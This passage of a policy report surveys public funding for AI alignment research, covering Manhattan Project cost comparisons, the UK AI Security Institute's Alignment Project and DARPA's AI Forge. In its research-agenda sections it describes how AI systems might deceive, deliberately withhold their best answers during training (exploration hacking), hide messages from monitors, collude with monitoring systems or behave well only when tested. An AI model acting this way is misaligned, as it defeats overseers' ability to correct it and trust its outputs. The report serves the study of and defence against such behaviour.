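| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% | About $130 billion |
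| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% | About $30 billion |

A program that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, about 0.4 percent, would spend about $128 billion a year in a $32 trillion economy. Because the 0.4 percent is rounded, the figure could be anywhere from about $110 billion to $145 billion. Even the low end is around 3,000 times the total funding of Britain's Alignment Project, which has to last for several years.

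Other ways of scaling up the cost give much smaller sums. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending, which would be a little over $70 billion today. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the project's average year would cost between $6 billion and $7 billion today. This is far below the $130 billion figure because the American economy is many times larger than it was in the 1940s. The $130 billion figure reflects the country's sacrifice at the project's peak, while the $6–7 billion figure is a better guide to what its people and materials cost.

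More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. An alignment program would have no such plants to build, and its nearest equivalent would be data centres. If research received the same 4 percent of $130 billion a year, it would get about $5 billion, still some 400 times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Alignment researchers probably couldn't usefully spend the full $130 billion unless most of it went on compute.

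### From safety to a race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended such a project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission emphasised partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment plan, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

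The Commission reversed the purpose of the 2023 proposals. Hammond wanted the companies to cooperate to stop them racing each other, whereas the Commission wanted the country to win a race with China. Others wanted a government project for security reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company, and gave this as a reason for deeper government involvement. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

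Stine's comparison suggests why the race version proved more popular in Washington. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were funded because leaders feared Germany and then the Soviet Union. The threat behind energy research was more diffuse and mainly economic, and its funding fell steadily in the 1980s. Alignment has no foreign enemy either, so even advocates of the safety version have borrowed the race version's argument. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, urged President Trump to start a Manhattan Project for controllable AI and said it would also preserve America's technological edge.

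An article in Lawfare agreed with the Commission that a large national AGI program was needed, but considered the Manhattan Project too narrow a model and preferred Apollo because it had drawn on more of society. Three other critics opposed the race to AGI itself: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

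### Would rivals let it happen?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes China and Russia would stand by while the United States built a system that could give it lasting military dominance. They argued that a rival would have strong reasons to stop the project before it finished, because the rival would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and everyone might die if the Americans lost control of the system.

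A rival could respond to such a program by stealing its secrets, corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, if these failed, threatening to bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The program would be harder to hide than the original Manhattan Project was in the desert, because a modern data centre draws as much power as a city and is visible from space.

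The argument is weaker against a program limited to safety. University grants for interpretability threaten nobody, and if the researchers publish, a rival can use the results too. A central laboratory that only studied existing models would be nearly as harmless. Hammond's plan is more open to the objection, because its secret government data centres would hold the most powerful models in the world. Chinese intelligence officers couldn't tell from satellite photographs whether those models were there for safety experiments or for war.

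Success at alignment could alarm rival countries. A general would hesitate to rely on a powerful system that might disobey orders, so solving that problem would make the system a better weapon. This is a good reason to publish alignment methods rather than stop looking for them, since an uncontrollable system would be dangerous to every country.

### Safeguards for a government takeover

A government might go ahead with such a project anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safeguards to make one less dangerous. It considers a scenario in which the US government has brought all AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

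Under the proposal, technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time compute increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The person who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

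A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether to continue. It would vote before and after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the developers would have to argue from evidence that the next step was safe, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but their advice wasn't binding.

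Two further teams would check the board's information. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate group would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. A fifth safeguard, an intelligence office, would track foreign progress and plan for crises such as stolen model weights or a threat of war. It would be independent of the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that poor estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

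The sixth safeguard is research into how countries could verify a treaty limiting AI, for example with controls built into chips. This work could take place outside the secret project and include foreign partners. The last safeguard is a limit on how far AI systems may speed up the project's research. If AI made the research thirty times faster, human reviewers might need thirty times as many hours to keep up.

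Hastings-Woodhouse sees one advantage in centralisation because a single project could apply the same limits to everyone in the country. However, the paper concludes that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to stop and wait. That would be acceptable for a project created to study alignment, but one that Congress had created to beat China would face strong pressure to waive the rules. Congress could also rewrite the law that gave the board its power.

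### How alignment differs from the bomb

The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew what they were trying to make. In December 1942 a team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and the main tasks left were to produce enough fuel and design a device that would set it off. They weren't sure which fuel they could produce in time, so the project paid for both enriched uranium and plutonium. In July 1945 they tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, and it exploded, which was clear proof that it worked.

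Alignment researchers have no such test, because a model that behaves well in every trial may have recognised that it was being tested. Researchers also disagree about how much work remains. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. A government therefore cannot set a realistic budget or deadline. Even with a clear goal, the Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times its original estimate, $2.2 billion instead of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

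Alignment looks more like energy research than like the bomb on two of Stine's criteria, the clarity of the goal and who uses the result. Energy researchers had to make supplies more varied, cheaper and cleaner at the same time, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Alignment researchers want models that follow instructions, refuse harmful ones and remain useful, and these aims can conflict too. The government was the only customer for the bomb, whereas private companies decide whether to adopt a new energy technology, as they would with a new alignment method. Hammond's plan partly deals with this, since the government would control the most dangerous training runs.

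Researchers can still test parts of the problem clearly by deliberately training models to misbehave, as Hammond suggests. If one team secretly gives a model a harmful goal, a second team can try to find it, and the first team can check the answer. A government could fund dozens of such contests and compare methods on the same models. The results would still leave some doubt, because a goal that a model acquires by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers put there. These tests suit prizes for specific advances better than the San Francisco Project's billion-dollar prize, since the judges would have no reliable way to recognise a complete solution.

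The Manhattan Project's strategy of pursuing two fuels at once suits alignment research better than its single deadline does. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment, because nobody knows which will work. Such a program needs long-term funding and many independent groups. It has less need for the wartime project's secrecy, which kept congressional leaders uninformed about work they were funding.

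### What Washington has proposed

As of early December 2026, neither the White House nor Congress appears to have proposed a Manhattan Project for alignment. The closest program in size and style is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes it as a "whole of nation effort" to use AI for scientific discovery, with the government's supercomputers, laboratories and data. Scientific American found that seven of the mission's 26 official challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security.

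Genesis has given the phrase "Manhattan Project" a third meaning, a program for AI in science. *AI-for-Science*, by the think tank SCSP, endorsed the label "Manhattan Project for the AI Era" for such work. Schmidt, who founded SCSP, has opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The two positions are compatible, though a national network of AI supercomputers could be used for either AGI or science.

The Trump administration's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

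Members of Congress who worry about safety have mostly turned to regulation. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a milder bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a new federal centre to address threats from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

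## The UK AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own researchers and funds outside ones. In February 2026, it announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project.

### Why the institute does both

AISI runs its own alignment grant program because it thinks the field needs more direction than an ordinary research council would provide. Such a council asks outside experts to rank the proposals it receives. In its alignment team's 2025 research agenda, AISI argued that the most useful research depends on what other researchers are doing, and that nobody fully understands how the different lines of work fit together. Researchers who choose their own problems tend to pick ones that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter just as much.

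The team responded by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. It took a proposed alignment method, wrote out the argument a developer would have to make for it, and marked the gaps. It then tried to turn each gap into a question that a specialist could answer without first becoming an alignment researcher, and looked for specialists to fund.

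One such gap was how to find the situations that would make a model misbehave. Once the team had defined that problem separately, interpretability researchers could work on it without having to understand the whole model, and people designing training methods could assume a solution and carry on with their own part. An organisation that did none of the research would find it hard to divide up the work like this, which is the best reason for keeping researchers and grants in the same organisation.

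AISI has also looked for help in fields that had little to do with AI safety. In August 2025 it advertised an alignment conference to users of the proof-checking software Lean on their forum, the Lean Zulip (2025). The invitation suggested that they could verify the software on which safety depends, or check mathematical results about safety. When one member asked, "Why complexity theory?", Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, replied with a link to the research agenda.

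Another advantage of AISI's place in government is that ministers can ask people who study alignment what a new finding means, without relying on the company that built the model. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it lists its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser too.

The drawback is that one small group influences the in-house research, the list of problems and the first selection of outside projects. If that group is wrong about which methods will work, it may pass over the applicants most likely to correct it. The arrangement also depends on keeping good staff, and the alignment team has since left AISI to found a new organisation, Resolution.

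### Staff and budget

AISI started in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It had about 30 technical staff by May 2024 and now has more than 100, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, and its staff have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

Only part of the £66 million funds alignment research. AISI also studies cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse, AI control, models' ability to do AI research on their own, and AI's influence on people's opinions.

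On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, nearly two years' worth of its existing budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is meant to help AISI understand AI's capabilities and risks by testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The announcement doesn't mention alignment, so none of the money is earmarked for it, but AISI could still spend some on alignment because research is one of the stated uses. The same package set aside £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, almost four times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

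AISI ran two smaller grant programs before the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the Systemic Safety Grants funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI failures, for example in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems, and asked for research that wouldn't happen without the grant.

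### Funders and terms

The Alignment Project opened on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Type of funder | From July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
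|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Research charities, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

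OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which is 21 percent of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The launch and award announcements don't break down the rest by funder, so it is unclear how much came from British taxpayers.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders said they would consider larger projects. Researchers can also receive compute that few universities could afford and regular advice from an AISI researcher. The program offers venture capital investment for work that could become a product. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country can apply.

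Ministers have presented the program mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes trust as one of the largest barriers to adoption and says that solving alignment would remove it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan made the same argument in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Irving's reason for the program was that powerful misaligned systems could act in ways people can't control, and that alignment research wasn't keeping up with AI development. The two arguments support different research, because customers' trust depends on today's products, while Irving was concerned about systems more capable than any on sale.

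OpenAI's reasons for paying outsiders were closer to Irving's. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI wants independent groups to pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans and would still matter if today's main methods failed. It says that its grant doesn't influence the choice of projects. The later discussion of additionality covers whether company money changes what a public fund supports.

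### The bet on theory

AISI's alignment team thought that no known technical method would reliably keep an AI system safe once it went beyond AGI. Experiments on current models might not be enough to fix this, because a future model could behave differently. A complete mathematical proof that a particular model is safe would be more convincing, but the team thought it might be too hard.

The team therefore aimed for something in between, which it called an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training process will produce a system with a desired property if the process has enough resources, such as training time, good human feedback and a large enough model. Researchers would need separate evidence that real training comes close to the conditions in the proof.

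The team chose honesty as the first property. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and an honest system could tell its users whether a plan was dangerous. Developers could also use honest systems for alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty is easier to define than good behaviour in general, and people can sometimes check it.

Much of the team's work was on a method called debate, which Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone, because each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, this training should teach the systems to be honest.

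A dishonest debater can get around this by hiding one false step in a very long argument. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. As the argument gets longer, the work of refuting it can grow exponentially, while the work of constructing it grows fairly slowly.

A newer version, prover-estimator debate, is designed to avoid the problem. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so it doesn't have to find the false step. A proof shows that the prover's claims will be correct most of the time if neither system could do better by changing its strategy.

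The proof needs several other assumptions, including that a small error about one of the smaller claims doesn't change the final answer much and that the estimator has more compute than the prover. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that every known version of debate is inadequate in some way.

Even a sound proof would leave two serious problems. First, it would guarantee good behaviour in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that gives a million answers could get about a thousand wrong. Random errors might be tolerable, but a capable misaligned system could make its errors when they would do the most damage.

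The second problem is that training may never reach the result the proof describes. A model could deliberately avoid giving its best answers during training, so that training never rewards them or changes its behaviour. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The team thought preventing it would probably require some understanding of the model's internals, so it expected to combine proofs with experiments.

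Two of the program's advisers support the emphasis on proof. On The Alignment Project's website, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln argues that guarantees suit problems where the solution must withstand optimisation pressure, which comes from a system that searches for any weakness it can exploit. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser points out that AI is also an attractive target for attackers. A method that passes every test may still fail against an attacker who looks for a case nobody tested.

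A reader who commented on the agenda expected debate to fail, but thought many of the agenda's questions would be useful to people working on other methods. This is a fair defence of the program, because research on how people judge arguments or how models hide information will be worth having even if debate never works. Theory also suits a public fund with little money, because a mathematician doesn't need a frontier model. But the most valuable result would be a proof that applies to real systems, and researchers are far from having one.

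### The agenda, field by field

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the program two goals: to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and to stop systems that do. The second goal belongs to AI control. The agenda divides these goals into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most practical. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. It also warned applicants that the amount of detail on debate mostly reflected its own teams' past work rather than the topic's importance.

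Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. Besides its use in debate, it could help show when a weak but trusted system can check the work of a stronger, untrusted one. AISI also wanted a way for computers to check informal arguments, such as a claim that a certain failure is extremely rare. Proofs about large models may be out of reach, but such checks would still be more rigorous than intuition.

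The central question for alignment research in information theory and cryptography is how much a model can conceal. Monitoring often involves reading a model's written reasoning, which would help little if the model could hide messages in ordinary-looking text. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, UK AISI asks for proofs of what monitoring can achieve. Proofs that a method can't work would also be valuable, since researchers could stop pursuing it.

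Economists have long studied how to delegate work to someone whose interests differ from one's own. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should offer a fixed share of the results. The proof assumes that the worker can't seriously harm the employer, but an AI system might be able to. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best if the employer had to weigh a system's usefulness against the chance of sabotage. It also asks how to stop AI systems from colluding when one is supposed to monitor another.

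Learning theory is the study of what a model learns from its training. Infinitely many rules fit any given set of training examples but give different results on other inputs. Which rule a model learns depends on choices such as its design and training method. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for a theory that predicts when a model is likely to become deceptive, so that developers could adjust the training while it is under way instead of discovering the deception in the finished model.

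The agenda also calls for experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It includes Hammond's idea of deliberately training models to misbehave as a way to test alignment methods. Methods for supervising more capable systems are hard to study because they often show a measurable effect only in very large models. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks for experiments that reproduce this supervision problem with small models, which would let researchers work faster.

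Training can teach a model to exploit people's mistakes. In OpenAI's earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest participants could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes testing whether human ratings of AI systems improve when people discuss them first, have more time, or have their ratings weighted less when they are unsure. It also suggests testing prover-estimator debate with people playing the AI systems, which nobody had tried when AISI wrote the agenda.

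Other parts of the agenda cover interpretability, AI control and probability. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* is about how to turn broad alignment questions into measurable tasks. Without such tasks, it would be hard to tell whether any of the other work was making progress.

### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, including a statement of up to 500 words on the problem and their plan for solving it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging them:

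- relevance to the program's goals;
- feasibility within the time and budget;
- originality;
- a clear route to practical use;
- a capable team with reasonable costs.

An application had to pass all five. AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent several weeks helping improve the full proposal. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to prevent them from favouring proposals they had helped write. A separate panel reviewed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions, though each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

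AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5 percent of all applications and 59 percent of the shortlist. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average was £450,000. The award announcement described the £27 million as "available", while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later reported that the program had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If the total includes Amazon's £5 million in computing credits, the average cash grant was about £370,000. At the £450,000 average, OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects.

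At the same average, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million, roughly 15 percent of the additional money that AISI received in October. Some of the 41 may have been too weak to fund, but all had passed the first review and then received expert help.

Some of the terms fit poorly with the aim of attracting newcomers. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the whole program. It wanted work to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and someone at the applicant webinar objected that this left no time to hire anyone. Grants could pay for salaries but not training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A professor who needs to find and train a postdoctoral researcher would struggle under these terms, though an economist could still apply familiar methods to a new problem.

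The intellectual property rules are more generous, since recipients own what they produce. The Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use the work and to license it to others. A company could therefore patent a useful method, but it could not stop the program's funders from using it.

### Five of the funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for Scientist AI. Bengio wants the system to explain the world and estimate what is true but have no goals of its own, because a system without goals should have no reason to deceive people.

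Part of the project changes how the model learns from the internet. A normal language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and attempts to manipulate each other. LawZero's system tracks where a statement came from and how trustworthy the source is. For example, it could record that a company called its product safe without treating that claim as fact.

Scientist AI has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that tests them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the testing component to pursue goals of its own as little as possible. LawZero will have to show that this still holds as the system becomes more capable, and that the written reasoning is the reasoning the system actually uses. Companies also want agents that can carry out long tasks, so Scientist AI may be most useful as a check on other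 systems.

Bengio is on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications, but the award announcement doesn't say how it dealt with this one.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, such as auction rules that get bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them. Information design is the study of what to let each participant know. Bergemann and Morris will model how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates.

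They will also study what an AI system should remember. Unlike an employer, who can't make a worker forget yesterday's conversation, a developer can erase a model's memory of it. This could affect whether a model behaves well only when it knows someone is testing it. AISI's agenda cites earlier game theory work that uses imperfect memory to represent a system unsure of its situation.

A project at Stanford by the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli studies the training process. During training, a procedure called an optimiser changes a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Many sets of weights produce few errors, and it is hard to predict which set an ordinary optimiser will find. If some of those sets produce an honest model and others a deceptive one, whether the trained model is honest depends partly on luck.

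Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. A standard optimiser is like a ball that rolls downhill and loses energy to friction until it comes to rest in a valley. Energy Conserving Descent treats training as motion without friction, so the ball keeps moving and spends more time in some places than in others. Physicists can calculate those proportions, which gives the probability of ending up with each kind of solution. The project will test the method on larger models and see whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

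The researchers will also test whether a change to a model's attention blocks, the parts that relate the words in a text to one another, makes training faster and improves performance. Companies would want an optimiser that did this whether or not it made models safer. Developing one would be a clear example of alignment research that also speeds up AI development.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a system misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy's project is the more ambitious because researchers have many examples of training going wrong but little theory for predicting which failures will become more dangerous as models improve.

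Apart from the optimiser project, most of these projects are unlikely to interest a company's product team, which suggests that AISI has followed its plan to support neglected work. It is too early to judge the results, since AISI announced the awards only in February 2026 and many projects may last more than a year.

### The second round

When it announced the awards, AISI said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August 13, 2026, AISI had written on the program's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and directed researchers to its grants page for news of later calls.

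AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and submit them in a future round. The change also affects the people who won grants. A complexity theorist who spends a year on alignment may go back to other work if the funding ends, and the program would lose much of what it gained by recruiting them. The £120 million announced in October is more than enough to pay for a second round, but the government hasn't promised to use it for one.

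## Programs run by science and defence agencies

The Alignment Project depends on an institute that was founded in 2023 and had backed away from a second round within six months of announcing its first awards. A government could instead send the money through agencies that have funded research for decades. In the United States the main candidates are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic science at American universities, and DARPA, the defence research agency. NSF has already funded some alignment research, and the two agencies now run AI Forge together. Britain's ARIA, a younger agency modelled on DARPA, has its own program.

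### Why use an existing agency

An existing agency can start quickly because it already has the legal power to award money, staff who write contracts, and outside experts who review proposals. Universities know its rules and have offices that handle its grants. A new institution has to build all of this first. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, was still short of staff years after it opened.

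Being long established also gives these agencies some protection from politics. NSF was founded in 1950 and DARPA in 1958, and both have survived many changes of government. The US AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2023, has already been renamed twice.

DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's spending on AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion and estimates that about 70 percent of its programs benefited from the technology. The agency ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. More recently, it gave $1.8 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University to test how reliably language models behave, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

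The Federation of American Scientists has argued that NSF and the White House science office should make AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will work as intended, a national research priority, and that agencies such as DARPA should contribute their expertise. But it warned that traditional bureaucracy could leave the government permanently behind. NSF aims to decide on most proposals within six months, and its grants often run for three years or more. Companies may replace the models under study several times before such a grant ends.

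An agency's long life doesn't protect any particular program, either. NSF has already started one grant program for AI safety and let it lapse.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023, with a budget of $20 million over two rounds. Open Philanthropy and an associated foundation, Good Ventures, paid part of the cost. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told AI safety researchers that the program had taken a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential.

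The call was broad but clearly included alignment research. Applicants could propose to work out a model's internal logic to find behaviour that black-box tests would miss. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary tasks. This rule was an early attempt to avoid spending public money on research that companies would do anyway.

NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. Much of the money went to engineers working on robots, vehicles and other physical systems, where safety means something like never hitting a pedestrian. Their methods can give strong mathematical guarantees but are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can specify everything it must not do as precisely as a minimum distance from a pedestrian. A Harvard project on the theory of generative AI safety was closer to what alignment researchers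 usually mean by safety.

The second deadline was in January 2024. NSF appears not to have held another competition under that name, and it hasn't published an assessment of what the program achieved.

### The origins of AI Forge

The current American program began with one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026). The sentence called for a technology program, led by DARPA with NSF and the AI centre at NIST, on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (the ability to keep working under deliberate attack). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal, arguing that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer and that this is unacceptable in a defence system.

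In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight unnamed frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of 15 research challenges, which DARPA published on June 1, 2026, in *AI Forge*, its guide for university teams that want to take part. DARPA intends to revise the list every six months.

DARPA justifies the program with a military version of the public-good argument. The armed forces need AI that works in life-or-death situations, acts faster than people can supervise, and passes strict certification. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Matthew Marge, the program's manager, wrote in slides for an August conference talk that "[t]he market will not solve this organically" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*).

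That argument is only partly convincing. Companies can make money from some of this work, because banks and hospitals also want AI agents that stay within their permissions and resist attackers. The argument is stronger for problems such as preventing leaks between classification levels, where the government is almost the only customer.

### The research agenda

The agencies have already revised the agenda once. For the second cycle, GovSignals, the software company that runs the program's online platform, lists nine challenges, down from the original 15, and a new fourth research area, AI assurance.

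| Research area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the causes of behaviour; tracing failures in long tasks; automating explanations; understanding agents; evaluating AI that does science | Predicting failures; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Steerability; records of where components came from; containment; correction during use; tests that predict real behaviour | Enforcing limits; checking steerability as goals and conditions change; controlling AI that does its own research |
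| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; attackers that adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Keeping a mission going under attack; recovering from a compromise |
| Assurance | None | Checking scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping the evidence for a system's reliability up to date |

Some of the change is rearrangement. For example, the challenge of evaluating AI scientists moved from interpretability to assurance. Corrupted training data and automated explanations no longer have their own headings, but teams may still be able to study them under the broader ones.

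The most significant addition is a separate challenge on AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own. In the first cycle, such systems came up mainly as an example of something that might need containing. If they begin to do much of the work of developing AI, a flaw in one could affect the next generation of models.

### Which challenges are alignment research

DARPA uses the term "AI control" more broadly than usual. It defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual definition of alignment. Its control agenda therefore includes both alignment research and AI control in the narrower sense of containing systems that may be misaligned.

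The steerability challenge is alignment research. DARPA blames many failures on badly specified goals and training that doesn't carry over to new situations, much the same two causes that Bengio and colleagues gave. It wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It wants researchers to build this behaviour into the model instead of relying on filters around it.

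Most of the interpretability work qualifies as well. Current methods often show only that an internal feature is associated with a decision, which isn't enough to predict what will happen if the feature is changed. DARPA wants researchers to show which mechanism caused the decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress. For instance, a team that thinks a particular pattern inside a model makes it give false answers can suppress the pattern and see whether the false answers stop.

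DARPA also wants to automate such explanations, because experts can't examine every large model by hand. However, an automated system might produce a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached its decision, and an operator who trusted that explanation would be worse off than one who had none. DARPA therefore requires a way to keep checking the explanations.

The challenge on scientific discovery, like AISI's work on debate, concerns how people can judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. DARPA is interested in using AI to help judge these answers and in ways to test whether the AI judges are reliable. The challenge on predictive tests concerns agents that can recognise a test. DARPA wants tests that introduce sudden disruptions, check for deception, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes instead of average performance.

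On a generous count, seven of the original 15 challenges are alignment research. These are the five interpretability challenges and two of the control challenges, steerability and predictive tests. The other three control challenges are mostly about limiting what an AI system can do or correcting it in use. The robustness challenges are mainly computer security, though they partly overlap with alignment. For example, a method for finding a hidden behaviour that an enemy planted in the training data might also find one that arose by accident.

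### What the military purpose changes

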